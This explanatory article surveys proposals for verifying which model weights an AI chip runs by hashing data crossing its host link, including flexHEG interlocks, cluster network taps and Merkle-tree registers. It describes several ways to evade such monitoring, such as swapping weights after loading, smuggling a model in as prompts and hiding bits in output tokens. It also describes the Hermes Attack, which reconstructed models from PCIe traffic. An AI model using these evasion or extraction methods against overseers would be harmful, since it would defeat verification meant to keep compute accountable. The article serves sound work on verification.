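# Verifying which model weights an AI accelerator runs by hashing what crosses its host link

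## What does it mean to verify which model a chip runs?

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, and every output of the model comes from arithmetic on them. A model with 30 billion weights is a file of tens of gigabytes, plus a comparatively tiny amount of code that fixes the order of the arithmetic. Two models can share that code and behave quite differently because their weights differ, so identifying which model a computer is running mostly means identifying which weights it is using.

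The model's arithmetic happens on an accelerator, which consists of a chip specialised for large matrix multiplications, such as a GPU or TPU, and the memory in its package. The accelerator sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, the host, which runs the operating system, reads files and sends the accelerator its work. The host link, usually PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express), connects the two. Since the weights usually reach the chip over this link, a device on the link, called a link monitor, could read the bytes as they pass, compute a short fingerprint of them and compare it with the fingerprint of a registered model.

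A matching hash would show that the registered model went into the chip. How much it would show about what the chip did afterwards depends on where the weights are stored during use and how often they move.

### From the disk to the chip

To load a model, software on the host reads the file of weights from a disk or network drive into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the host's processor. The software may change the data on the way, for instance by converting the numbers to another format or cutting large matrices into pieces for several chips. The driver then tells the accelerator the address of the weights in host memory and the address where they should go. The accelerator fetches them by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes another component's memory without a processor copying the data.

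The weights cross PCIe as a stream of small packets and end up in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the accelerator's processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe HBM as where an accelerator keeps the state of its workload. That state includes the weights and, during training, the gradients, which determine how the weights should change.

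From then on, the chip no longer needs the host's copy of the weights, and the host can delete it. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word), an ordinary dense model uses nearly all of its weights once. The chip has to read them from HBM every time because its faster internal memory is far too small to hold them. The weights still come from HBM when one pass through them serves a whole batch of users, or when an architecture uses only some of them for each token. Meanwhile, the host link carries prompts, commands and finished tokens.

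### Sixty gigabytes

An example shows how lopsided this traffic is. A model with 30 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 60 GB. The H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA (2022) introduced with its Hopper architecture, has 80 GB of HBM, so the model fits with 20 GB to spare for intermediate results. But the model is 1,200 times too large for the chip's 50 MB cache.

NVIDIA lists the H100's PCIe bandwidth as 64 GB/s in each direction. (The often-quoted figure of 128 GB/s combines both directions, but loading a model uses only one.) At that rate, the model's 60 GB cross the link in 0.94 seconds. In the same description, NVIDIA lists the HBM bandwidth as 3 TB/s, so the chip can reread the entire model about 50 times a second (3,000 GB/s ÷ 60 GB) without any weights crossing the link.

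These are peak rates, and a load straight from a slow disk is limited by the disk's speed. The memory figure also varies by version. NVIDIA's later H100 datasheet lists 3.35 TB/s for the version that mounts directly on a server board and 2 TB/s for the plug-in card, which would allow about 56 and 33 rereads a second. At either rate, the chip would read through the weights well over 100,000 times in an hour of full-speed use. But the weights would be visible on the link for only one second, during loading, so a monitor that started two seconds late would miss the whole model.

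Newer chips widen the gap, at least where the host link is still PCIe:

| Chip | HBM | HBM bandwidth | PCIe, one direction | Time to load 60 GB | Rereads of 60 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3 TB/s | 64 GB/s | 0.94 s | 50 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 0.47 s | 133 |
| Rubin, in the NVL72 rack | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 0.47 s | 320 |

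The last two columns are calculated from the others. The PCIe figures for Blackwell and Rubin are half of the 256 GB/s that NVIDIA's technical overview of the Rubin platform lists for both directions combined. That overview lists sixth-generation PCIe for Blackwell as a whole, but Lockwood's hardware notes, which are also the source of the B300's memory figures, list it as one of the B300's upgrades over the earlier B200. Some Blackwell chips may therefore load at the H100's rate.

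Many pages still give an older, higher figure for Rubin's memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's current specification for the NVL72 rack gives 19.2 TB/s per GPU. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), the company lowered it from 22 TB/s in September 2026 without an announcement, and the new totals for its eight-GPU board work out to only about 16.25 TB/s per GPU. That would still allow about 270 rereads a second.

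NVIDIA also connects its own processors to its GPUs with NVLink-C2C, a faster host link than PCIe. NVIDIA's overview lists its bandwidth as 900 GB/s in the Blackwell generation and 1,800 GB/s in the Rubin generation, again for both directions together. The NVL72 specification gives the Rubin figure for a module with two GPUs, so one GPU may receive 900 GB/s when it loads alone and perhaps half that when both load at once. The 60 GB would then cross in roughly 0.07 to 0.13 seconds. A monitor on this link would have to keep up with several times the data rate of PCIe.

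NVLink-C2C also makes it less clear what counts as loading weights, because it lets programs treat host memory and HBM as one pool. A GPU could compute with weights that stay in host memory and cross the link each time it needs them. The arrangement a verifier faces can depend on the server as much as on the GPU, because NVIDIA offers its eight-GPU Rubin board with either its own Vera processors or conventional x86 ones.

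The example is small by 2026 standards. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1 TB even at one byte per parameter, which is too much for three Rubin GPUs to hold. Each chip then receives only a share of the weights, so a verifier has to combine the data that crossed several links.

### Fingerprints, promises and signatures

Any scheme of this kind involves a prover, which operates the chips and makes a claim about them, and a verifier, which checks the claim without taking the prover's word for it. The prover usually has reason to keep the weights secret, since they may be its most valuable property. A few cryptographic tools let the two work together anyway.

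A hash is a short value computed from data of any length so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the value is 32 bytes long whether the input is a sentence or a 60 GB model. Changing one bit of the model produces a completely different hash.

Checking a single hash over 60 GB requires all 60 GB. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the data in blocks, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. Split into 1 MB blocks, the example model has 60,000 blocks, and a verifier who knows the root can check any one of them using 16 other hashes, about half a kilobyte in total.

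A hash or a root can also serve as a commitment. The prover publishes it before anyone has seen the data, and then cannot substitute different data without detection. A developer could register a model by publishing only the root of its weights and keeping the weights secret. This secrecy is limited, because anyone who already has a copy of the weights can hash it and recognise the model.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own state or something it has measured. The device signs with a key that its hardware protects, so the operator cannot simply write the statement. Petrie and Aarne describe schemes in which keys inside the host processor and the GPU sign a record of the software on the machine at the start, and another key then signs any code or data that follows. A link monitor would similarly have to attest to the hash it computed, the time, and the chip at the other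 end of the link. It would also have to sit where traffic cannot bypass it, which is the purpose of what Petrie and Aarne call an interlock.

Two copies of a model can have different hashes even if most people would call them the same model. The H100 can compute with 8-bit numbers, which NVIDIA says halve the storage and double the throughput of 16-bit formats. An 8-bit copy of the example model may give nearly the same answers as the original, but its hash is completely different. A verifier can therefore register only a particular sequence of bytes in a particular format, and a provider that serves the model in two formats needs two entries.

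### Load, residence, use, exclusivity

"This chip runs model M" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is the load claim, that the bytes of M crossed the link to the chip. This event takes about a second on the H100 in the example, and a monitor that correctly hashes the traffic once has permanently established the claim.

The residence claim is that M's weights are in the chip's memory at a stated time. Loading M at 9:00 doesn't prove that it is still there at 9:05. The operator could send M across the link, wait for the matching hash, and then overwrite the memory with something else, which would leave the load claim true but make the residence claim false. Replacing all 60 GB takes another second, so the operator could swap the weights even between frequent checks. A monitor that kept reading the link would detect the second transfer, and the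 verifier could then ask about it.

Even if M stays in memory, the use claim, that a given output was computed with M's weights, can be false. The H100 in the example has 20 GB free, enough for a second model of 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each if it needs almost no working memory, or a somewhat smaller one if it needs more. The operator could leave M untouched in its 60 GB and use the second model to answer every prompt. Anyone who inspected the memory would still find M complete and correct, even though it was idle. On a chip with 288 GB, the operator would have 228 GB free and could keep three more models of M's size there.

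The exclusivity claim is that the chip ran no other model during a stated period. It can be false without any deception, if a provider keeps its promise to answer one customer's requests with M but serves another customer with a different model on the same chip. Operators have good commercial reasons to share chips this way, and NVIDIA lets them split an H100 into as many as seven isolated instances, each with its own share of the memory. The smallest instances, at about 10 GB each, could not hold the 60 GB model, but an 8 GB registered model could run in one while other models ran in the other six.

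Exclusivity is a different kind of claim from the other three, and harder to verify, because the verifier must show that something did not happen. One observation can establish that weights were loaded, but establishing exclusivity requires accounting for everything the chip did in the period and every route by which other weights could have got in. A gap of a few seconds in the record doesn't affect a load claim the verifier has already confirmed, but it may make exclusivity impossible to establish.

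The claims are ordered by how much a verifier learns from each, but a claim does not always imply the one before it. A chip that stood idle all day satisfies exclusivity without having used M at all. Weights can be resident without having crossed the host link, if they arrived another way or the chip produced them itself. But if the link is the only way in, and the monitor has covered it without a break since the chip was powered up with empty memory, the absence of a matching load shows that M's bytes did not arrive. This would expose a provider that never loaded the model it sells, which is the laziest kind of cheating and may well be a common one.

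### Who would want the check

A customer who pays for a named model needs to verify the least. The provider may be tempted to save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed version of the same one. With half as many bytes to read per pass, the chip in the example could go through the weights 100 times a second instead of 50. The customer needs the use claim only for their own requests, whatever else the chip does. The provider would presumably not take chips apart to save money.

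A regulator with a list of approved models needs more than a customer does. It needs a form of exclusivity that allows any model on the list, and needs it for every chip within its reach, because knowing that an approved model ran is of little use if an unapproved one ran as well. The regulator also has some advantages over the customer. Petrie and Aarne point out that under domestic regulation a cloud provider could act as a trusted intermediary, and that a large effort to attack the verification hardware might be difficult to hide from a national authority. According to them, existing security features may be enough in this setting, although they would probably not withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted access to the machines.

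Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that major powers will hesitate to restrain themselves without credible assurance that their rivals are doing the same. Open inspection could provide that assurance, but it would expose national secrets and could speed up the transfer of technology between rivals. A neutral inspector trusted by all sides would be hard to find. Comparing hashes avoids some of these problems because a match can confirm a model's identity without revealing its weights. But a state that has signed an AI treaty would have to show that its whole fleet runs only the models it has declared, and it keeps the chips in its own buildings and has the means to tamper with them. Even perfect evidence about that fleet would not show whether the state has other, undeclared chips.

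The same authors describe a use in which the model's developer wants the verification. In what they call controlled deployment, a developer lets its model run in another country, but only on particular devices and with its safeguards in place. The developer knows which weights it sent but needs to know whether they are still in use, since an operator who can alter them after loading may be able to train the safeguards away.

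## Who has proposed fingerprinting what enters an AI chip?

In 2024, researchers proposed sealing every AI accelerator in an enclosure with a small processor that would read everything going in and out. Two papers from 2026 propose hashing the network traffic of whole clusters instead of monitoring individual chips. Both ideas involve reading data on its way to AI chips, which is most of what a link monitor would do. But none of these proposals includes a complete scheme for hashing a model's weights on the host link and comparing the result with a registered model.

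### A small processor beside every chip

The 2024 proposal is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A brief memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), outlines its parts. A secure processor checks whether the chip's work complies with agreed rules, sensors monitor for physical tampering, and a battery or other backup keeps both running when the power fails. If someone breaks in, another mechanism permanently disables the chip.

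The memo also gives an example of an interlock, in which executable instructions must pass through the secure processor before the accelerator can load them. These instructions contain the program but not the weights, so an interlock that read only instructions could not distinguish two models with the same code.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, described a fuller design. Its secure processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can check the source and content of whatever comes in. The enclosure also contains the accelerator's memory, so nobody could bypass the processor to load weights without opening the enclosure.

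Ideally, the secure processor would see the chip's instructions, its inputs and outputs, snapshots of its memory and its usage counters. But chip designs are secret and complicated, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that a verifier could fully trust what the chip reports about itself. They suggest that, at a minimum, everything entering or leaving the chip could pass through the secure processor, which would make it very close to a link monitor.

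The interim report also comes closest to proposing a check on models. The secure processor would sign what Petrie and colleagues call receipts, which record what data a chip processed and how. A receipt could show, for example, that a model with a given hash took fewer than a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, without revealing anything else about it. Chips that serve models to users could then refuse to run any model above a certain size unless it came with a receipt showing that it had passed the required safety evaluations.

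To enforce that rule, the secure processor would have to recognise the model someone is trying to run. Comparing hashes is the obvious way, but the interim report does not explain how the processor would pick the weights out of the incoming traffic or compute their hash.

Receipts would support more than the load claim. An operator could combine all of a month's receipts to show that a group of chips did no AI work that month, with the secure processors attesting to the chips' idle hours. This is a form of exclusivity, though Petrie and colleagues admit that parts of it remain unsolved. For instance, an operator might bring in the results of undeclared computation disguised as training data.

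### The accelerator as a black box

Petrie and Aarne addressed that problem in 2025 in a more detailed version of the design. They call the secure processor a guarantee processor and put the interlock on the main path into the accelerator. If data and instructions have no other way in, the interlock can monitor them, and nobody has to understand or trust the inside of the chip. The chip's maker then has fewer secrets to share, and engineers can adapt the interlock to a new chip more quickly.

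An interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which gets harder closer to the chip. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, at 900 GB/s, which is less than a third of the HBM's bandwidth but several times that of the PCIe host link. By this measure, the host link is the easiest of the three places to put a monitor. The simplest interlock they describe only lets the guarantee processor read a buffer on the path, without doing any encryption.

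An interlock that treats the chip as a black box monitors only its inputs and outputs. To check the computation in between, the guarantee processor would recompute random samples of the chip's results. Petrie and Aarne would like this processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to double-check one of the GPU's 192 main processing units. This recomputation is meant to verify the use claim.

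Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside engineers to build an interlock. The card connects a server to the rest of the cluster, and data centre operators can replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million in research and take two to four years if the integration goes smoothly.

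The network card is in the wrong place for checking weights, though, because weights loaded from a server's own disk cross the host link without passing through the card. The specification also requires only enough buffer on the card for the guarantee processor to read a small fraction of the passing data. The card would need extra circuits to hash a whole model. Without them, the verifier could only check some blocks against a Merkle tree.

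### Hashing data from outside

Petrie and Aarne propose hashing incoming data in their most detailed example, which counts the FLOP used to train a model. The operator first switches each accelerator off and on to clear its memory. Each interlock then keeps a log of the work done by its own accelerator and by every other accelerator whose results have reached it. The interlock attaches this log to any data it sends to another chip.

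A developer could defeat the count by finishing part of the training elsewhere and importing the result as ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock would hash data from outside the cluster and add the hash and the amount of data to the log. The hash would later have to match one from an auditor who had inspected that data. Even a log with a million sources would need only about 30 MB.

Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash someone recorded long enough ago, perhaps on a public blockchain. Suppose it stops every training run at 10^26 FLOP and requires outside data to be three months old. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP would have to wait before each restart from the previous result, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take at least 30 months in total.

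The result the developer carries from one run to the next is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. An interlock that followed this rule would hash incoming weights because they are outside data. If the verifier compared those hashes with a register of models instead of an auditor's list of datasets, the same equipment could support a load claim. Petrie and Aarne do not take this step. Their log is meant to show how much computation went into a model, regardless of which model it is.

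### From single chips to whole clusters

All of this hardware takes time to build and deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a flexHEG system built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work on it, to displace older chips in frontier development. The 2026 papers propose network-based approaches that can be added to existing data centres sooner.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a Secure Gateway Device, a type of network tap (a device that copies or intercepts the traffic on a cable). They would place it on the link between a data centre and the outside world, just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Guards and sensors would have to ensure that no other link exists.

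The device first overwrites packet header fields that have no fixed value, such as port numbers, with random numbers that neither side controls, because an operator could hide messages in those fields. To generate a number, the prover's and the verifier's machines each commit to a value, reveal it, and combine the two values bit by bit. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could hide messages in the gaps between them.

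It then hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. If the verifier later selects a hash, the prover must supply the data behind it for inspection in a secure facility.

Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the data centre. They acknowledge that a tap on the outside link does not directly prevent the work. They also do not limit hidden messages in incoming traffic, because users can send whatever prompts and files they like. An operator could bring in an unregistered model disguised as customer uploads. The device would hash those bytes like any others, but the hashes would not show that they were weights. A model that was already inside before the device was installed would leave no trace on the link.

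Outgoing traffic has a gap as well, because AI outputs can vary slightly for innocent reasons, and an operator could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues expect that replaying the computation more exactly could close most of this gap.

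So far the device exists only as a design. Its designers simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They point out that other researchers have already built packet-cleaning hardware for links of that speed, and they expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* fits such taps into a larger system for a treaty between rival states. Cankaya wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The system can monitor units much smaller than a data centre, down to a pod of a few hundred accelerators. The verifier challenges a random selection of hashes, and the prover supplies the data behind them to computers in an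 isolated room, which repeat the original computation and check whether the model is on an approved list.

This is meant to establish the use claim for the sampled computations. The taps also commit the prover to all other traffic, so the system is meant to establish exclusivity too.

### Why the taps do not look for weights

One of Cankaya's example treaty rules would require developers to commit to every checkpoint of their models. The taps do not look for registered weights, even though this rule would create a register of them.

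The main reason is that Cankaya wants to catch more than unapproved models. The hardest violation in his threat model is an operator who runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The weights would match the register, but the prompts and answers would reveal the misuse, so the taps need to capture those too. His rule is to "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

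Sampling reduces the work of auditing. If each check reliably catches a false record, 300 random checks without a failure give the verifier 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the records are false. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the cluster. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater risks being caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

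Committing to everything also lets the taps stay simple. A tap sits inside the prover's building and reads the prover's secrets, so Cankaya wants it to have almost no software to attack. He suggests fixed circuits that read the packet headers but never interpret the contents. To recognise a model, a tap would have to reassemble packets into files and parse their formats, and each of these tasks would give an attacker more to exploit.

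The drawback is that the hashes don't correspond to files. A tap might cut a file of weights into thousands of pieces, with the first and last pieces containing parts of something else, so the verifier cannot compare these hashes directly with the model's registered hash. Instead, the prover can supply a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which file or request. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the computers in the isolated room can reassemble the data and check it.

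Cankaya also has to choose which of a cluster's networks to tap. The frontend network connects the servers to users and administrators, the compute network connects accelerators that work on the same calculation, and the storage network carries large files such as checkpoints. Cankaya prefers the frontend because the other two carry far more data, which makes taps expensive, and because the delay from cleaning packets would hurt their performance. In addition, the compute network carries mostly arrays of intermediate numbers, which mean little without the text they belong to, and that text travels over the frontend.

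His cost estimate for frontend taps assumes that frontend traffic is at most about a hundred times what users' requests and answers would need. He lists the actual makeup of that traffic as an open question.

A tap on the frontend is useful for learning what an operator does with a cluster but poorly suited to identifying weights, because a pod with storage inside the monitored perimeter can load different models without sending them across the tap. Cankaya notes that monitoring training would require either a larger perimeter or taps on the compute and storage networks. Those networks are so fast that the taps would probably have to sample traffic at random.

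| Proposal | Where the monitor sits | What it hashes | Who has to trust it | What it aims to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG memo | Between the chip and its instructions | No hashing described | Both sides | Compliance with agreed rules |
| Petrie and colleagues, interim report | Between the chip and everything outside its enclosure | Models named in receipts, by an unstated method | Both sides | Use and exclusivity |
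| Petrie and Aarne | On the path into the chip, or in the network card | Data from outside the cluster | Both sides | Use, and the FLOP behind a model |
| Cankaya and colleagues | On the data centre's outside link | Contents of all packets | Each side trusts its own devices | Exclusivity, by exposing undeclared results |
| Cankaya | On the frontend link of a pod or cluster | Contents of all packets | Each side trusts its own devices | Use for sampled work, and exclusivity |

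### Whose hardware does the hashing?

A monitor must read the weights to hash them, so the prover will not want one that the verifier built in secret. The verifier relies on the monitor's output, so it will not want one that the prover built in secret either.

The flexHEG solution is a guarantee processor that both sides can trust. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and letting each side compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. This check is more practical for a guarantee processor than for a GPU, because a guarantee processor can be small and simple and contains no trade secrets. They also suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, because their regular structure may make hidden changes easier to spot.

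The enclosure then protects the processor from tampering. If the aim is only to verify what a chip has done, the enclosure need only show afterwards that someone opened it. It needs to disable the chip only if the prover also makes promises about the future. A check on weights could therefore use the simpler kind of enclosure if inspectors can visit.

Enclosures may not work well against states. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification scheme for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best available enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. An enclosure for an AI chip also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

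Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" the search for general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, three decades of work in nuclear arms control on electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust have produced only extremely simple chips.

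He proposes instead that each side trust only its own devices. In Cankaya and colleagues' tap, the verifier relies on one processor to compute the hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibre sends a copy of those hashes to the prover, who recomputes them from the stored traffic and would see if the verifier's device sent anything else. The prover's equipment then passes the hashes on with fresh timing, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that nothing has changed. Both sides must inspect the splitters, but these contain no electronics and have very little room for hidden functions.

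This arrangement has its own weaknesses. A device can leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the two sides need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. A mismatch also doesn't show whether someone cheated or a component failed. Someone has to guard the building constantly, because the taps are useless if the prover can run another cable around them.

The two camps share some ideas. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, although they warn that a single compromised one might then sabotage the chip. They mention that an enclosure could be as large as a data centre, which is similar to Cankaya's guarded building. The bigger difference is that an interlock can block a forbidden model before it runs, while a tap can only help expose it later. Cankaya accepts this limitation because he assumes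 treaty members want to avoid getting caught.

For hashing weights alone, Cankaya's approach seems the better fit between rival states, because two devices that receive the same bytes must produce the same hash, whoever built them. Giving both devices the same bytes is difficult, however. His taps read light from optical fibre, which a piece of glass can split, but PCIe inside a server usually runs over copper. Copying a copper signal at PCIe speeds generally takes active electronics, which both sides would then have to trust.

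## How is link traffic turned into a fingerprint of a model?

Suppose both sides trust a device that copies the signal on the host link. The copy is a stream of small packets travelling in both directions, and nothing in them marks which ones carry weights. The monitor has to find those packets and restore their order, which is probably harder than the hashing itself. It then has to hash the weights in a way that someone with only the model's file could reproduce.

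### From packets to transfers

A GPU mostly fetches its weights itself, rather than having the host's processor send them in PCIe write packets, which carry a destination address along with the data. The GPU sends a read request with an address in host memory, and the data comes back in one or more completion packets. A completion contains a tag that matches it to its request, but not the address in HBM where the data will go, so the monitor can't simply sort these packets by destination address.

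Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) showed in *Hermes Attack* that a thief could steal a model by reassembling this traffic. They placed a commercial PCIe analyser between the host and each of three NVIDIA consumer GPUs, and recorded the traffic while a small image-recognition model classified a single image. They rebuilt three models this way, with between 270,000 and 15 million parameters, in 5 to 17 minutes each. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

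A verifier has an easier job than a thief because it only needs to recognise weights whose hashes it already has, and it can demand the prover's help. But it has to handle 60 GB, whereas Zhu and colleagues handled at most 60 MB.

Zhu and colleagues first kept only the GPU's read requests and the completions that answered them, so a monitor needs to record both directions of the link. PCIe can deliver completions for different requests out of order, but it delivers the completions for any single request in order. The researchers therefore joined the completions that shared a tag, then sorted the joined pieces by the order of the requests.

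The monitor also has to find where one transfer ends and the next begins. The host sends the GPU commands that give the type, size and destination of each transfer, but NVIDIA does not publish their format. Zhu and colleagues worked out the format by sending known data and looking for that data in the recording. For very large blocks of parameters, the software used a different command, which left out the size and travelled separately from the data, so they had to calculate the size from the dimensions of the model's layers.

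The addresses in the packets are only a partial guide to which data belongs together. They are physical addresses, so memory that a program treats as continuous can have gaps. Software also reuses addresses. With the larger models, one tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weight matrix of a layer) would arrive at an address in GPU memory, the GPU would copy it elsewhere, and another tensor would arrive at the same address. A monitor that sorted everything by destination would mix the two up, so it also has to track when data arrives.

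Most of the recorded packets had nothing to do with the model. For a digit-recognition model with about 540,000 parameters, processing a single image produced 1,077,756 data packets, of which only about 20,000 were useful. Zhu and colleagues think most of the others handled start-up and synchronisation. The useful share would presumably be much higher for a 60 GB model, because this one takes up only about 2 MB at 4 bytes per parameter.

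The number of packets would be a bigger problem. The 60 GB fill about 117 million packets at 512 bytes of data each, the largest size Zhu and colleagues describe. A monitor on the H100's link would have to sort 125 million packets a second.

### From transfers to a signed record

Once the bytes are in order, the monitor cuts them into blocks, hashes each block and combines the hashes into a Merkle root. Smaller blocks locate a difference more precisely but produce more hashes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system that checks models and datasets on a GPU, uses blocks of 8,192 bytes by default. At that size, the 60 GB model would have 7.3 million blocks, whose hashes take up 234 MB. With the 1 MB blocks of the earlier example, the hashes take up only about 2 MB, but a mismatch locates the difference to within a megabyte instead of 8 kilobytes.

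The monitor then signs a record containing the root, the amount of data, the time, and the identities of the monitor and the chip. A serial number on each record would let the verifier notice a missing one. To identify the chip, the monitor could send it a random number, which the chip would sign with a key in its hardware. Signing is fast because the monitor signs only a short record, not the model. Gan and Ghodsi measured about 9 milliseconds for a 558-byte record.

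The time in the record has to come from a clock that the prover cannot change. Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for their guarantee processor. Cankaya and colleagues' design needs no shared clock, because the hashes reach both sides at practically the same moment and each side can add its own timestamp. A link monitor could do the same if it had a live connection to the verifier, but it would need a reliable clock of its own if it stored its records for later inspection.

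The last step is to look up the root in a register of models. NVIDIA already has something close to one. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. Each signature comes with a manifest listing the hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which turns text into tokens). The signature covers the whole manifest and sits in a separate file, so signing leaves the model unchanged. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate.

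Gan and Ghodsi use a similar format, from the software-signing project Sigstore, and can add a hash for each layer of the model, which matters a good deal for a link monitor.

### Why the hash of the file does not match

OMS hashes identify files, but a file does not cross the host link in one piece. The software that loads the model reads the file's header and keeps it on the host. It then sends the tensors, not necessarily in file order, and may first join several small ones into a large one. It may also add padding to align each tensor in memory. If it converts 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones on the way, none of the blocks it sends will match those in the original file. When the model runs on several chips, each link carries only part of it.

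Other data also travels among the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the GPU's programs and the model's inputs arrive through the same kind of command as the weights. A difference in any of this data changes the hash of the whole transfer, even if the chip ends up with exactly the right model.

A small example shows the effect of splitting. Suppose a model has two tensors, A and B, and the register divides each into four blocks of rows, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. An operator can run the model on two chips or on four:

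| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chips | A1 A2 B1 B2 | A3 A4 B3 B4 | – | – |
| Four chips | A1 B1 | A2 B2 | A3 B3 | A4 B4 |

If each monitor hashes everything on its link as one piece, the two-chip arrangement gives two hashes and the four-chip arrangement gives four. All six hashes differ from one another and from the hash of the file.

Now suppose that the monitors hash the blocks separately. Writing h for the hash function, the register's hash for tensor A is the root of a small Merkle tree:

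h( h( h(A1), h(A2) ), h( h(A3), h(A4) ) )

With two chips, the monitor on link 1 can supply the left half of this expression, h( h(A1), h(A2) ), and the monitor on link 2 can supply the right half. With four chips, each monitor supplies the hash of one block. The verifier combines these hashes and gets the same root in both cases.

This works because the cuts between chips fall on the boundaries between blocks. Multi-chip designs do not guarantee this by themselves. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) outlines a system in which each GPU hashes its own share of the model and a Merkle tree combines the hashes. The paper's sample code splits the model into one share per GPU and passes each share's hash to the tree, so the root would apparently change if an operator moved the same model from two GPUs to four.

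In practice, serving software also splits some matrices by columns, so each chip gets a piece of every row. The register could allow for this by dividing each matrix into a grid of tiles. With a four-by-four grid, a split into two or four parts in either direction gives each chip whole tiles. The monitor would need the matrix's width to match bytes to tiles. A split across three chips would still fail unless the register used a finer grid. Small tensors are often not split at all, so the verifier would see the same hash on every link.

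Gan and Ghodsi also implement a lattice hash, which makes the order of the blocks irrelevant. It hashes each block together with its position in the model and then adds up the results. The additions can happen in any order and on any chip:

total = h(1, block 1) + h(2, block 2) + … + h(n, block n)

Each result is a row of 16-bit numbers, and the rows are added column by column, with any overflow discarded. In the example, the two partial sums from two chips add up to the same total as the four from four chips. The monitor still needs the position of each block, and the verifier must count a tensor only once if several chips received a copy.

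The main drawback of a lattice hash is that an attacker who can vary millions of blocks can search for changes that cancel out in the sum, so the hash needs to be much longer than an ordinary one. Gan and Ghodsi use 64 bytes, which may be too short if the prover can choose the weights freely.

### Agreeing on what to hash

The strictest remedy is a fixed loading format. The prover would always send a registered model in the same order, with the same blocks and padding, and would mark where the load starts and ends. The monitor could then hash the data as it arrived, without having to interpret NVIDIA's undocumented commands. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the related idea that a protocol could require the prover to send specially formatted information to network taps during a workload.

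A prescribed layout would burden the prover, whose engineers choose layouts that run fast on a particular chip and change them often. They would have to either accept slower service or have the GPU rearrange the weights after loading, which would add a step between the bytes the monitor hashed and the bytes in use.

If the prover supplies a manifest listing which parts of the traffic belong to which tensor, as in Cankaya's cluster system, the loading software does not need to change. A false manifest could not make a different model match the registered hashes.

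The prover could still disguise a second model as prompts, as it could with the network taps, but checking the volume of traffic may help catch this. A chip that received 100,000 tokens of prompts a second, at 4 bytes per token, would need about 14 hours to receive 20 GB, so 20 GB of "prompts" in one second would look suspicious. However, some servers keep a model's intermediate results in host memory and send them back to the GPU later, which can produce large transfers even when the prover is honest.

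If the monitor has the manifest before the load, it can split the traffic at tensor boundaries and produce hashes that match the register directly. If the manifest comes afterwards, the monitor's blocks will not line up with the tensors, as with Cankaya's taps, and the prover will have to supply the data again for checking.

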